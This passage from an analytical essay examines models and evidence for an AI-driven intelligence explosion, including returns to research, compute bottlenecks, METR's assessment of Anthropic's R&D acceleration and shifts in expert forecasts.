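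They also share some weaknesses. Measuring research effort by the number of staff leaves out the extra chips those staff used. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) counts both staff and chips. It assumes that total effort has roughly tripled each year and uses an estimate that efficiency has also tripled each year, which gives r = 1. But it also mentions a newer estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year, which would put r at about 2.1.

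A more awkward problem is that many past improvements may have raised efficiency only because companies were also training larger models. Tadepalli reports a study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, of which only about 2.6-fold was independent of scale. If only the scale-independent part counted, r would be about 0.1 and a software explosion would be impossible.

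That reading is probably too pessimistic. Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers knew larger computers were coming, which may be why they found methods that work best at large scale. With a fixed supply of chips, they might look for different methods, though nobody knows how many exist.

### Tom Davidson's takeoff models

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, has done more than anyone else to develop models of this kind. His 2023 report for Coefficient Giving presented one of the first formal models of an AI takeoff, and in it he called the software explosion a "software-only singularity". He has since studied whether such an explosion would happen, with Eth, and how fast and how large it would be, with Houlden.

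The size of an explosion depends on how far software can improve before it reaches a limit. If there is room for ten doublings, efficiency can grow about a thousandfold, and if there is room for twenty, about a millionfold. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates this limit from opinion rather than measurement. The researchers interviewed people about how far efficiency might go beyond that of the human brain, then had others review the guesses. One author later agreed with a critic that the real uncertainty was much wider than the model allowed for, and accepted that a wider range would make really dramatic explosions more probable. It would presumably also make small ones more probable.

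Holding the number of chips fixed is a simplifying assumption, not a forecast. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill describe two feedback loops besides software: AI could design better chips, and AI and robots could build more of them. More capable AI also brings in revenue that pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues, drawing on a 2026 paper by Davidson and three economists, show that loops too weak to sustain themselves individually can do so in combination. But loops that run through factories and power stations are slower, so they make eventual acceleration more likely without making it sudden.

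### When chips for experiments run short

The simple equation counts only the thinking in research and leaves out the experiments. AI researchers have to test their ideas by training models, which requires chips. If a company had a million AI researchers but no more chips than before, most of them could be stuck waiting to run their experiments.

How much this matters depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments, which Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, express as an elasticity of substitution. There are three cases:

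- **Above 1:** Extra thinking can make up for missing chips, and an explosion still requires only that r exceeds 1.
- **Exactly 1:** Extra thinking counts for less. An explosion requires r multiplied by labour's weight in research to exceed 1.
- **Below 1:** Research effort hits a ceiling set by the chips, however many AI researchers there are. An explosion is possible only if ideas get easier to find as software improves.

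In the middle case, if labour and computing power have equal weight, the r of 1.2 in the earlier example (λ = 0.6, β = 0.5) falls to 0.6. Each doubling then takes 115% as long as the last, instead of 93%. Progress would accelerate only if labour had more than five-sixths of the weight. The third case nearly rules out acceleration, because it would require ideas to get easier to find as software improved, and human researchers could then have set off an explosion without any help from AI.

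Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek, using data from 2014 to 2024. Over those years, researchers' wages rose while computing power got cheaper. If companies responded by using far more computing power per researcher, that suggests one can replace the other. This method gave an elasticity of 2.58, which is easily high enough to allow an explosion.

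Whitfill and Wu then accounted for the need to scale up experiments along with the best models. In this version, they counted how many experiments a company can run at close to full scale. The price of one such experiment has risen faster than wages. They estimated an elasticity of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that thinking can't replace experiments at all.

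So the same 27 observations support opposite conclusions depending on whether researchers need raw computing power or full-scale experiments, and they don't show which is true. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that this could make the second estimate in particular badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to final training runs and 90% to experiments, which makes the assumed ratio look doubtful. They suggest that companies could give randomly chosen teams extra staff or extra chips and see which helps more. This would be expensive but would provide much better evidence than anything published so far.

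Eth and Davidson think there are ways around the shortage of computing power for experiments. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run more experiments of a fixed size. This doesn't help if every efficiency gain also goes into a more ambitious flagship model, because realistic tests then have to grow just as fast. AI researchers might instead get better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. If they kept improving at this, the limit that computing power places on progress would keep rising.

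Training time is a separate obstacle. If a new model takes three months to train, it can't start designing its successor until then. Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient software can also shorten training runs. It can, but a company that uses an improvement to finish training sooner can't also use it to train a more capable model, so each model improves less on the last.

### When AI can't do every task

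AI may also do only part of the research. The simple equation assumes that enough weak researchers can replace one brilliant one. Tadepalli finds this implausible, since it would mean that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Tadepalli therefore divides AI research into many tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of computing power. An explosion needs both to improve fast enough, and neither can replace the other:

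- If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks almost instantly and everyone waits for people to do the rest.
- If only capability improves, the same amount of AI labour has to cover more and more tasks.

The human bottleneck is less severe if extra work on one task can make up for too little on another. Suppose AI can do 90% of the tasks and is available in unlimited amounts, so human researchers can concentrate on the remaining 10%. If each task still needs its full share of work, research speeds up at most tenfold. If work on one task can replace work on another to the degree that Tadepalli considers most likely, the limit is about 370-fold. Anyone who argues that the last 10% of tasks will hold everything up therefore has to explain why so little of this substitution is possible.

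Tadepalli measured capability using time horizons from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. For the best models, it has doubled every 131 days since 2023. A little under half of this progress came from software, and the rest from more computing power. Given how long METR's tasks take people, each doubling would automate about 60% of the work AI still can't do.

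On these figures, capability is improving more than three times as fast as an explosion requires, while efficiency has returns of 1.07, barely above the threshold. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, varying each uncertain number within the range that published evidence allows, and both conditions held in 49% of them. Tadepalli stresses that this isn't the probability of an explosion. The result depends on how wide those ranges are, and the model leaves out the shortage of chips for experiments.

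The simulations are more useful for showing what we need to find out. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of them. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth led to an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Measuring efficiency growth exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while how fast time horizons grow made almost no difference. This weakens the case for treating charts of longer and longer tasks as evidence of an approaching explosion.

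I would trust the result for capability less than the one for efficiency, were it not for the guesswork in both.

METR built its tasks to test AI systems, and real research may include many more projects that take months than those tasks do. In this model, AI that is better than the best people at choosing what to investigate also counts only as an efficiency gain, so the model doesn't cover an intelligence explosion driven by superhuman judgement.

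AI may help with some parts of research much more than others, which could produce a temporary spurt of progress. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that uses a chip at 50% of its capacity. AI can improve that code quickly, but only by a factor of two. They think progress is more likely to accelerate first in areas where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and mathematics. AI could then advance quickly in those areas while the rest of the economy changed much more slowly.

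### Thorstad's case against the singularity

David Thorstad thinks believers in the singularity have never justified the growth they predict. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but he rejects the claim that its intelligence will then keep growing at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond ours. He considers such growth so unlikely at the outset that only very strong evidence could make it credible.

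Fast growth often stops. A famous 1960 model extrapolated the accelerating growth of the world's population and predicted that it would become infinite by 2026. By the time that year arrived, population growth had been slowing for decades.

Thorstad expects AI to slow down mainly because ideas get harder to find. Drug companies got more than forty approved drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, took eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971.

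The growth equation already includes this effect, as β, so the examples don't settle whether acceleration would continue. The chip example even suggests that it could. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times over those 43 years, while research effort doubled only about four times, which gives an r of about 5. Chips aren't AI software, and making them takes factories, but the example shows that r can be far above the threshold even when research gets much harder.

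Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is stronger, since one step that can't be sped up limits the whole process. Believers in a fast takeoff can reply that researchers will turn to whatever is holding them up, but the evidence on experiments doesn't show that they could always fix it. Thorstad also mentions physical limits, such as transistors only about ten atoms wide. These would restrict a hardware explosion more than a software one, at least until software reached the limits of existing chips.

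He also argues that exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings and weather prediction. Whether gains look linear depends on the scale used to measure them, as Walsh had observed. In chess, each extra 400 rating points multiplies the ratio of a player's expected score to a fixed opponent's by ten, so linear growth in ratings is exponential growth in the odds of winning. For an intelligence explosion, the scale that matters is how much research AI gets done, which chess ratings don't measure.

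Thorstad's strongest objections are to particular arguments, such as Chalmers's proposal that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers's evidence was that a fairly small difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to a huge difference in what they designed, since Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one example from the very beginning of computing, when there were still easy discoveries to make. He adds that it confuses intelligence with skill at design, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer.

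Both objections are right, and the first also applies to estimates of r, which cover about a decade of progress. Returns could fall later. The estimates are much better evidence than the story about Turing, but they can't show that growth would continue through many further generations of AI.

Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* is more detailed. He divides the design effort going into AI by its "recalcitrance", meaning how much effort each unit of improvement takes:

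rate of improvement = design effort ÷ recalcitrance

If AI supplies all the effort in proportion to its intelligence, constant recalcitrance (the difficulty of making further improvements) gives ordinary exponential growth. An explosion needs recalcitrance to fall. Bostrom gives several reasons why it might be low. For example, people might quickly improve the first computer copy of a human brain by simplifying it, or make an AI more capable by training it on a whole library. Thorstad accepts that this could happen, but says it shows only that a new technology has some easy early improvements. Bostrom himself conceded that improvements to brain copies might soon bring diminishing returns. Thorstad is right on this point, because a list of possible improvements doesn't show how long improvements would continue.

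### Replies to Thorstad

In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Davidson and a co-author respond to critics like Thorstad. They distinguish a strong version of the singularity hypothesis from a weak one, and argue that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. They also use evidence from machine learning to argue that even strong growth is plausible.

The first part of this reply is convincing. In the example above with an r of 0.8, software became a thousand times more efficient in a little over two years, even though progress slowed with every doubling. Thorstad's objections to endless acceleration don't rule that out. A critic who wants to rule it out has to argue against the initial jump, most likely by showing that a shortage of chips would make a hundredfold increase in AI researchers nearly useless.

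A reader of an early version doubted that twice as many AI researchers would do twice as much research, because copies of an AI are identical, while people bring different training and ideas to a project. One author answered with a thought experiment about a talented engineer called Ava. A company that keeps hiring eventually has to take weaker people, whereas every copy of Ava is as good as the first, and the copies can learn different things and work on different problems. The reader agreed about the first few copies, but thought that a company made up entirely of Avas would share all her blind spots.

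This is a disagreement about λ. Past estimates come from companies that employ many different people, so they will be too high for AI if its copies keep having the same ideas. Companies could reduce this problem by using several models, but only if the models approach research differently.

*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* accepts that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable, but considers it credible that self-improvement could quickly change what AI can do in ways that matter for safety. This middle position fits the estimates better than either Good's "unquestionably" or Thorstad's view that the falsity of the hypothesis should be uncontroversial.

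### Is the loop five to ten times too weak?

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam, usually an optimist about technology, argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026) that an explosion isn't close. He estimated that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He still expects AI to progress far faster than almost any other technology, and he says he could be wrong.

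Naam illustrates the strength of the loop with the model by Cunningham and colleagues. In that model, progress sustains its own acceleration if three numbers multiplied together exceed 1:

1. The return to research, which they put at 1.
2. The proportional increase in research effort from each extra point of AI capability.
3. The number of points of capability gained from better software, which they put at about 6.5 for each unit of growth in efficiency. This means that a doubling adds about 4.5 points.

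Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. With the first and third numbers fixed, each point has to increase research effort by about 15% for progress to keep accelerating. They compare this with a survey in which Anthropic's staff said AI made them four times as productive. The company's models had gained 16 points since a time when the benefit was uncertain, so the compound increase was about 9% per point. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but if it were correct, the increase per point would be more than half of what is needed.

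Naam's gap is much larger. In the same model, it would mean those 16 points had raised total research effort by only about 30% to 65%, rather than fourfold. This is plausible, because faster programming can raise total research effort by much less than it raises programming speed.

A second estimate of the effect of capability gives a gap of similar size. Cunningham and colleagues multiply the share of research spending used to run AI researchers by the value of a more capable AI compared with more copies of the old one. They put that value at 0.15 to 0.3, based on a 2023 study. If a company spent 10% of its research budget on running AI, the result would be 0.015 to 0.03, which is 5 to 10 times below the threshold of 0.15. The 10% is illustrative because companies don't publish the share.

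That share will probably change. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the part of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues expect the loop to strengthen as models improve, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. A loop too weak to sustain acceleration while AI assists human researchers could become strong enough once AI does most of the research.

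This reply is weaker if a more capable AI is worth only 0.15 to 0.3 on their measure, because a company would then have to spend at least half its research budget on running AI to reach the threshold. At the lower value, even the whole budget would fall just short. Believers would have to show that the 2023 figure is too low. They have a reasonable argument, because the figure comes from tasks where more computing at the time of use can make up for a weaker model. On the hardest research problems, weaker models may not be enough however many are run, and a better model would then be worth far more.

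Naam also argues that AI progress shows no sign of runaway growth, and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources. This is weak evidence about r because, while people do most of the research, the growth equation predicts steady progress from growing resources whether r is 0.8 or 1.2. The evidence will become stronger if AI takes over more of the research and the pace still doesn't change.

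The economics blogger Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay, was agnostic about its conclusion and thought it rested on many assumptions. In November, Smith (2026) doubted in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* that people worried about AI safety should focus on an explosion at all. He had already written that AI was superhuman in many respects, and that the AI of 2040 would look godlike with or without an explosion.

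## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Published estimates of r are based on research done by people. By the autumn of 2026, AI was doing enough of the work inside the leading companies that outsiders could look for its effect directly.

Estimates of the speedup differ widely depending on what is measured. In the second quarter of 2026, engineers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, were each adding about eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are improving only about twice as fast as before.

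Both figures can be right, because writing code is one part of research, and research is one of several things that make a model better. A gain in coding therefore shrinks at each stage. Evidence is also scarcer at the later stages. Anyone can test whether a model can fix a bug, but finding out whether AI as a whole is improving faster, and whether AI is the reason, takes information from inside AI companies.

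### What models can do in tests

METR estimates a model's time horizon by timing skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and having the model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve of the model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

In METR's report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found that AI models' time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours, more than three working days, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them.

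Anthropic's internal tests support the same conclusion. Tom's Hardware reports that on the hardest and vaguest coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In another test, each new model tries to make some training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

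The 27-hour estimate is uncertain, partly because METR treats the average time of the people who succeeded at a task as exact, even if only a few people tried and some of them failed. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, forum writer ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis to include that uncertainty. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons were much less certain. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put a 27-hour horizon anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time could also be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, because the times for those tasks would then be too short.

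Some tenfold increases in task length are harder for AI than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes a person. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models had passed half an hour by March 2025, so their gains since then have come in the harder range, which makes the recent trend more impressive than the early one.

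None of this shows that AI is causing the trend. Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of capability and checked how well each predicted data that wasn't used to fit it. Three of the four measures, including time horizons, showed strong evidence of acceleration. But the acceleration seemed to come from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and a new method like this can speed up progress whether people or AI came up with it.

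METR's results also depend on which tasks it can score. Models have improved at coding and mathematics partly because a computer can check their answers, so they can practise on huge numbers of problems. Choosing a research direction gives no such quick feedback, so METR added some tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new AI tests useful, though designing such tests is part of METR's own job. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

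This is consistent with METR's 27-hour figure. A model can succeed half the time at three-day programming tasks and still be poor at judging which questions are worth asking. It may save its user a lot of time if checking the result is quicker than doing the work. But it can't yet replace the user, and the skills it lacks are close to what AI researchers call research taste, the ability to pick experiments worth running.

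### How much of the work AI does

Test scores don't measure how much companies use a model. In January 2026, *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that the existing evidence was insufficient to measure how far AI had automated AI research. Outsiders depended almost entirely on what the companies chose to publish.

Anthropic said in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from about 1% five months earlier. Claude leads a task if it can do most of it from a high-level prompt while people only supervise. By August, AI was at least collaborating in more than 90% of the work, but it did none of it entirely on its own.

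IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains where the figure comes from. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July 2026, and sorted them into 542 categories at various levels of detail. Claude examined how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model then rated each kind on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

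So Claude was grading its own work, and any tendency to overrate its contribution would inflate the figure. The scale also has discrete levels, so if AI's contribution to many tasks rose from just below "leads" to just above it, the share could jump from 1% to 26% while the working day changed much less. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to let independent evaluators from several organizations monitor these figures from inside the company, which should help with the self-grading problem.

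The share of the work that AI does is different from how much it speeds up the whole. If AI finished 26% of the work instantly and gave no help with the rest, the remaining 74% would take as long as before, and the whole would go 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The true effect could be larger because AI helps with most of the other tasks, or smaller because people have to write the instructions and check the results.

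OpenAI has published less information of this kind. It said in September that its systems routinely complete research and development tasks that would take its staff days, according to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, the summary of a paper published that month. The statement gives the length of the tasks but not their share of the work. OpenAI's hundredfold increase in the computing used for internal AI coding shows heavy use, but not what the company got for it.

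More than twenty researchers wrote the paper, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that they wrote it in a personal capacity. They argue that only thousands of people work on frontier AI research today, whereas a company could run the AI equivalent of millions of researchers. In some of the paper's tentative extrapolations, AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028.

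METR's newer figures give a similar date. Three months of full-time work is about 500 hours, a little over four doublings from 27 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, AI would reach 500-hour tasks in early 2028. But that would be at a 50% success rate on tasks with checkable answers, and a company would need more reliable AI to hand over its research.

The researchers also infer that the loop could overcome diminishing returns and the hardest tasks to automate, and so pack years of progress into months or less. They call the evidence for this preliminary. The automation figures are good evidence that the workforce is changing quickly, but they can't show what a much larger AI workforce would achieve with the same chips, or how soon it would run out of easy discoveries.

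### From more code to more research

Stan reports that AI's share of the code Anthropic approves rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Code per engineer increased eightfold, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, concluded from the eightfold increase that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output under every standard economic model he tried. In a simplified model where coding has a third of the weight in research and nothing else changes, an eightfold increase in coding multiplies output by the cube root of eight, which is two.

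Kwa's calculation assumes that code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. If AI writes three lines where an engineer would have written one, the eightfold increase is equivalent to less than a threefold one, and research output in the same model rises by only about 40%. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusion.

Another approach is to ask people how much AI helps them. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent said AI had tripled the speed of their work but raised its value by a factor of only 1.4 to 2, depending on the question. METR expects speed to overstate value, probably partly because people use AI for things they wouldn't otherwise have bothered to do. Asked the same question about three dates, respondents said AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 for March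 2027. METR saw tentative reasons to think even these figures were too high.

In the spring, Anthropic staff reported a fourfold productivity gain, which met with a lot of scepticism. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explained that, taken literally, the figure meant Anthropic would be equally happy to lose all its AI tools if its technical staff could instead do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. It judged this very unlikely. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and criticised its small sample and the coarseness and framing of its questions. By the autumn, staff were informally reporting a gain of about twelve times.

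An experiment would be better than a survey. The usual design randomly chooses which tasks developers may use AI on, then compares how long the two groups of tasks take. This is becoming hard to do because developers no longer want to work without AI. METR (2026) reported in February that developers held back tasks they would hate to do without it. AI probably helps most with those tasks, so an experiment that excludes them will tend to underestimate AI's value. METR was considering shorter, more intensive experiments, in which developers might be more willing to follow the rules.

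### What it takes to double the pace

Even if researchers get ten times as much done, AI progress doesn't become ten times faster. Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, explains why in a personal post, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), working backwards from a doubling of overall progress to the labour uplift behind it. Cotra had no part in METR's assessment and hadn't seen its unredacted version.

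Models improve partly because companies train them with more computing power and partly because the software gets more efficient. AI researchers can speed up only the second part directly. If each part used to supply half of the progress, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software progress has to triple before the overall pace doubles:

½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2

If software used to supply two-thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra gives a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and how much of it is due to AI.

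Software progress needs both researchers' labour and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally, its pace grows with the square root of labour, so tripling the pace takes nine times the labour and doubling it takes four times. Cotra adds that faster progress uses up the easier discoveries sooner, so the labour uplift has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. After several months, the uplift needed might be about tenfold. She calls this estimate very uncertain but notes that it is close to the twelvefold uplift that staff report. Redwood Research had guessed in April that doubling the pace would take about five times the labour.

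By the same calculation, if AI doubles the value of researchers' work, as the typical respondent to METR's survey said it did in March 2026, software progress becomes 1.4 times as fast and overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. That increase is small enough to be hard to distinguish from the normal variation between one model and the next, so AI could make researchers' work much more valuable for some time before anyone saw the effect in the overall pace of progress.

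Whether an increase in labour could double the pace of AI research depends on how well labour can substitute for experiments. If it can't substitute at all, as one of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates suggests, no increase in labour would be enough.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the best evidence so far about the overall pace. METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, a restriction that news reports tended to omit. AP (2026), for example, reported that the company was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year before.

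METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working on the estimate from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power used for training, staff numbers and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the data covered unreleased models, but METR didn't have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems.

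Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published text, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it.

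What remains in public is mainly a measurement on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other choices of analysis | 1.1–2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

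METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of the apparent speed-up is measurement error. Alternatively, Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Walsh's old question about scales applies here too. "Twice as fast" means that Anthropic's models gain twice as many index points a year. That is twice as much progress only if a point near the top of the index represents as much improvement as one lower down. The confidence interval doesn't account for that uncertainty.

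The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that unreleased models rule out the possibility that Anthropic's scores jumped once, when Mythos appeared, and otherwise rose at the usual rate. The public models alone could be explained that way. He also points out that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, so it is unlikely to have found one merely because it was looking for one. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

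Anthropic had been more cautious in its August risk report, which said AI was making the company's research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reports that the company was less confident in this than before because its most concrete tests no longer picked up improvements. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the leading indicators in that version.

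The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters only because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at 2. The company has to recognize "dramatic" acceleration once progress is twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic said in the filing for its share offering that it might meet the threshold imminently, and Cotra thinks it already has.

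### Was AI the cause?

METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. Its reasons are redacted. If the estimate is right, AI has made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, using the conversion in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the speed-up. But Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that chips used for experiments, rather than training, account for a large part of it. A company has a strong reason to buy more of these chips when its researchers have more ideas to test.

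The argument uses a model from Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45. Tripling software progress would take about 7.4 times as much labour if research computing stayed on its old trend, but only three times as much of each if the two grew together. Tadepalli finds that allowing for extra research computing brings AI's share of the acceleration below half.

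A software intelligence explosion would have to keep going on a fixed supply of chips, so the part of the speed-up that came with new chips doesn't count as evidence for one. It is still fair to credit AI with that part when predicting next year's pace at a company with plenty of money, if the company wouldn't have bought the chips without AI. The most helpful figure would be how much research computing Anthropic added over the year, compared with its earlier trend.

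Human discoveries may also explain the acceleration, at least its early part. METR thinks other factors probably played a larger role than AI in late 2025. When Mythos Preview scored far above the trend in the spring, Anthropic credited the gains it could identify to human research rather than to help from AI, according to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. The model also seems to have belonged to a new, larger class of models, which would make some of the jump a one-off.

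Tom Davidson (2026) doubts that this helps sceptics much. In *Updates from METR report*, he divides the loop into stages: a better model supplies more research labour, more labour raises total research effort, and more effort produces a better model. If AI caused the speed-up, the first stage is stronger than he had thought. If it didn't, progress has become easier to make, and the last stage is stronger. Either way, he argues, anyone who accepts that progress is faster has to conclude that some part of the loop is stronger than they had thought.

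Tadepalli's objection partly answers the argument that some stage of the loop is stronger than people believed, because extra chips can speed up progress on their own. But extra chips would have to explain nearly all of the acceleration for the loop to be as weak as people thought, and Tadepalli doesn't claim that they do.

Davidson also thinks the result rules out the most pessimistic view of bottlenecks, that more labour would achieve almost nothing without more chips. He changed his mind only slightly about the middle stage as a whole, because a shortage of chips could still slow progress later, when AI supplies a hundred times the labour rather than ten. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding too. Naam's estimate implies that even a loop that has doubled the pace may be too weak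 to keep raising it.

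## How have the views of researchers and expert forecasters moved?

Few people have seen internal data like the data METR studied at Anthropic, so most AI researchers and forecasters have to judge from published results and their own work. Several groups have surveyed them, some since well before ChatGPT. In 2023, researchers began to expect human-level AI much sooner than they had before. Their views on what would happen after it arrived barely changed, at least up to October 2023, when AI was still doing very little AI research.

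### Dates before and after ChatGPT

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran an early survey in 2012 and 2013. They got 170 answers from four groups, two recruited through conferences on the theory of AI and on artificial general intelligence. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that by 2040 AI would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

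AI Impacts began a larger series of surveys in 2016, led by Katja Grace. It emails researchers who have published at leading AI conferences and asks some of them when there will be "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks others when machines will be able to do every occupation. Both questions are about what is feasible, so respondents should ignore how long employers would take to adopt the machines.

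ChatGPT came out between the second survey, in summer 2022, and the third, in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the third survey, which had 2,778 respondents. The table gives the year by which the combined forecast reached a 50% chance.

| Survey | Machines can do every task | Machines can do every occupation |
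|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The date in the first column barely changed for six years, then moved 13 years earlier in just over a year. Respondents put human-level AI 45 years away in 2016 and 24 years away in 2023, which breaks the old pattern of forecasts always placing it about the same number of years away.

Counting the years remaining can overstate how much people have changed their minds. The forum post *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022) described the timeline as eight years shorter than in 2016, but six of those years had passed between the surveys. The predicted date had moved only two years earlier, or one year earlier once AI Impacts corrected its calculations.

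The 13-year shift is more modest in terms of probability. The 2022 forecast gave a 10% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2060, and a straight line between those points puts the chance by 2047 at about a third. The forecast a year later put it at a half, so the odds had roughly doubled. Christiano had planned to update by about the same amount on transformative AI if AI won Olympiad gold.

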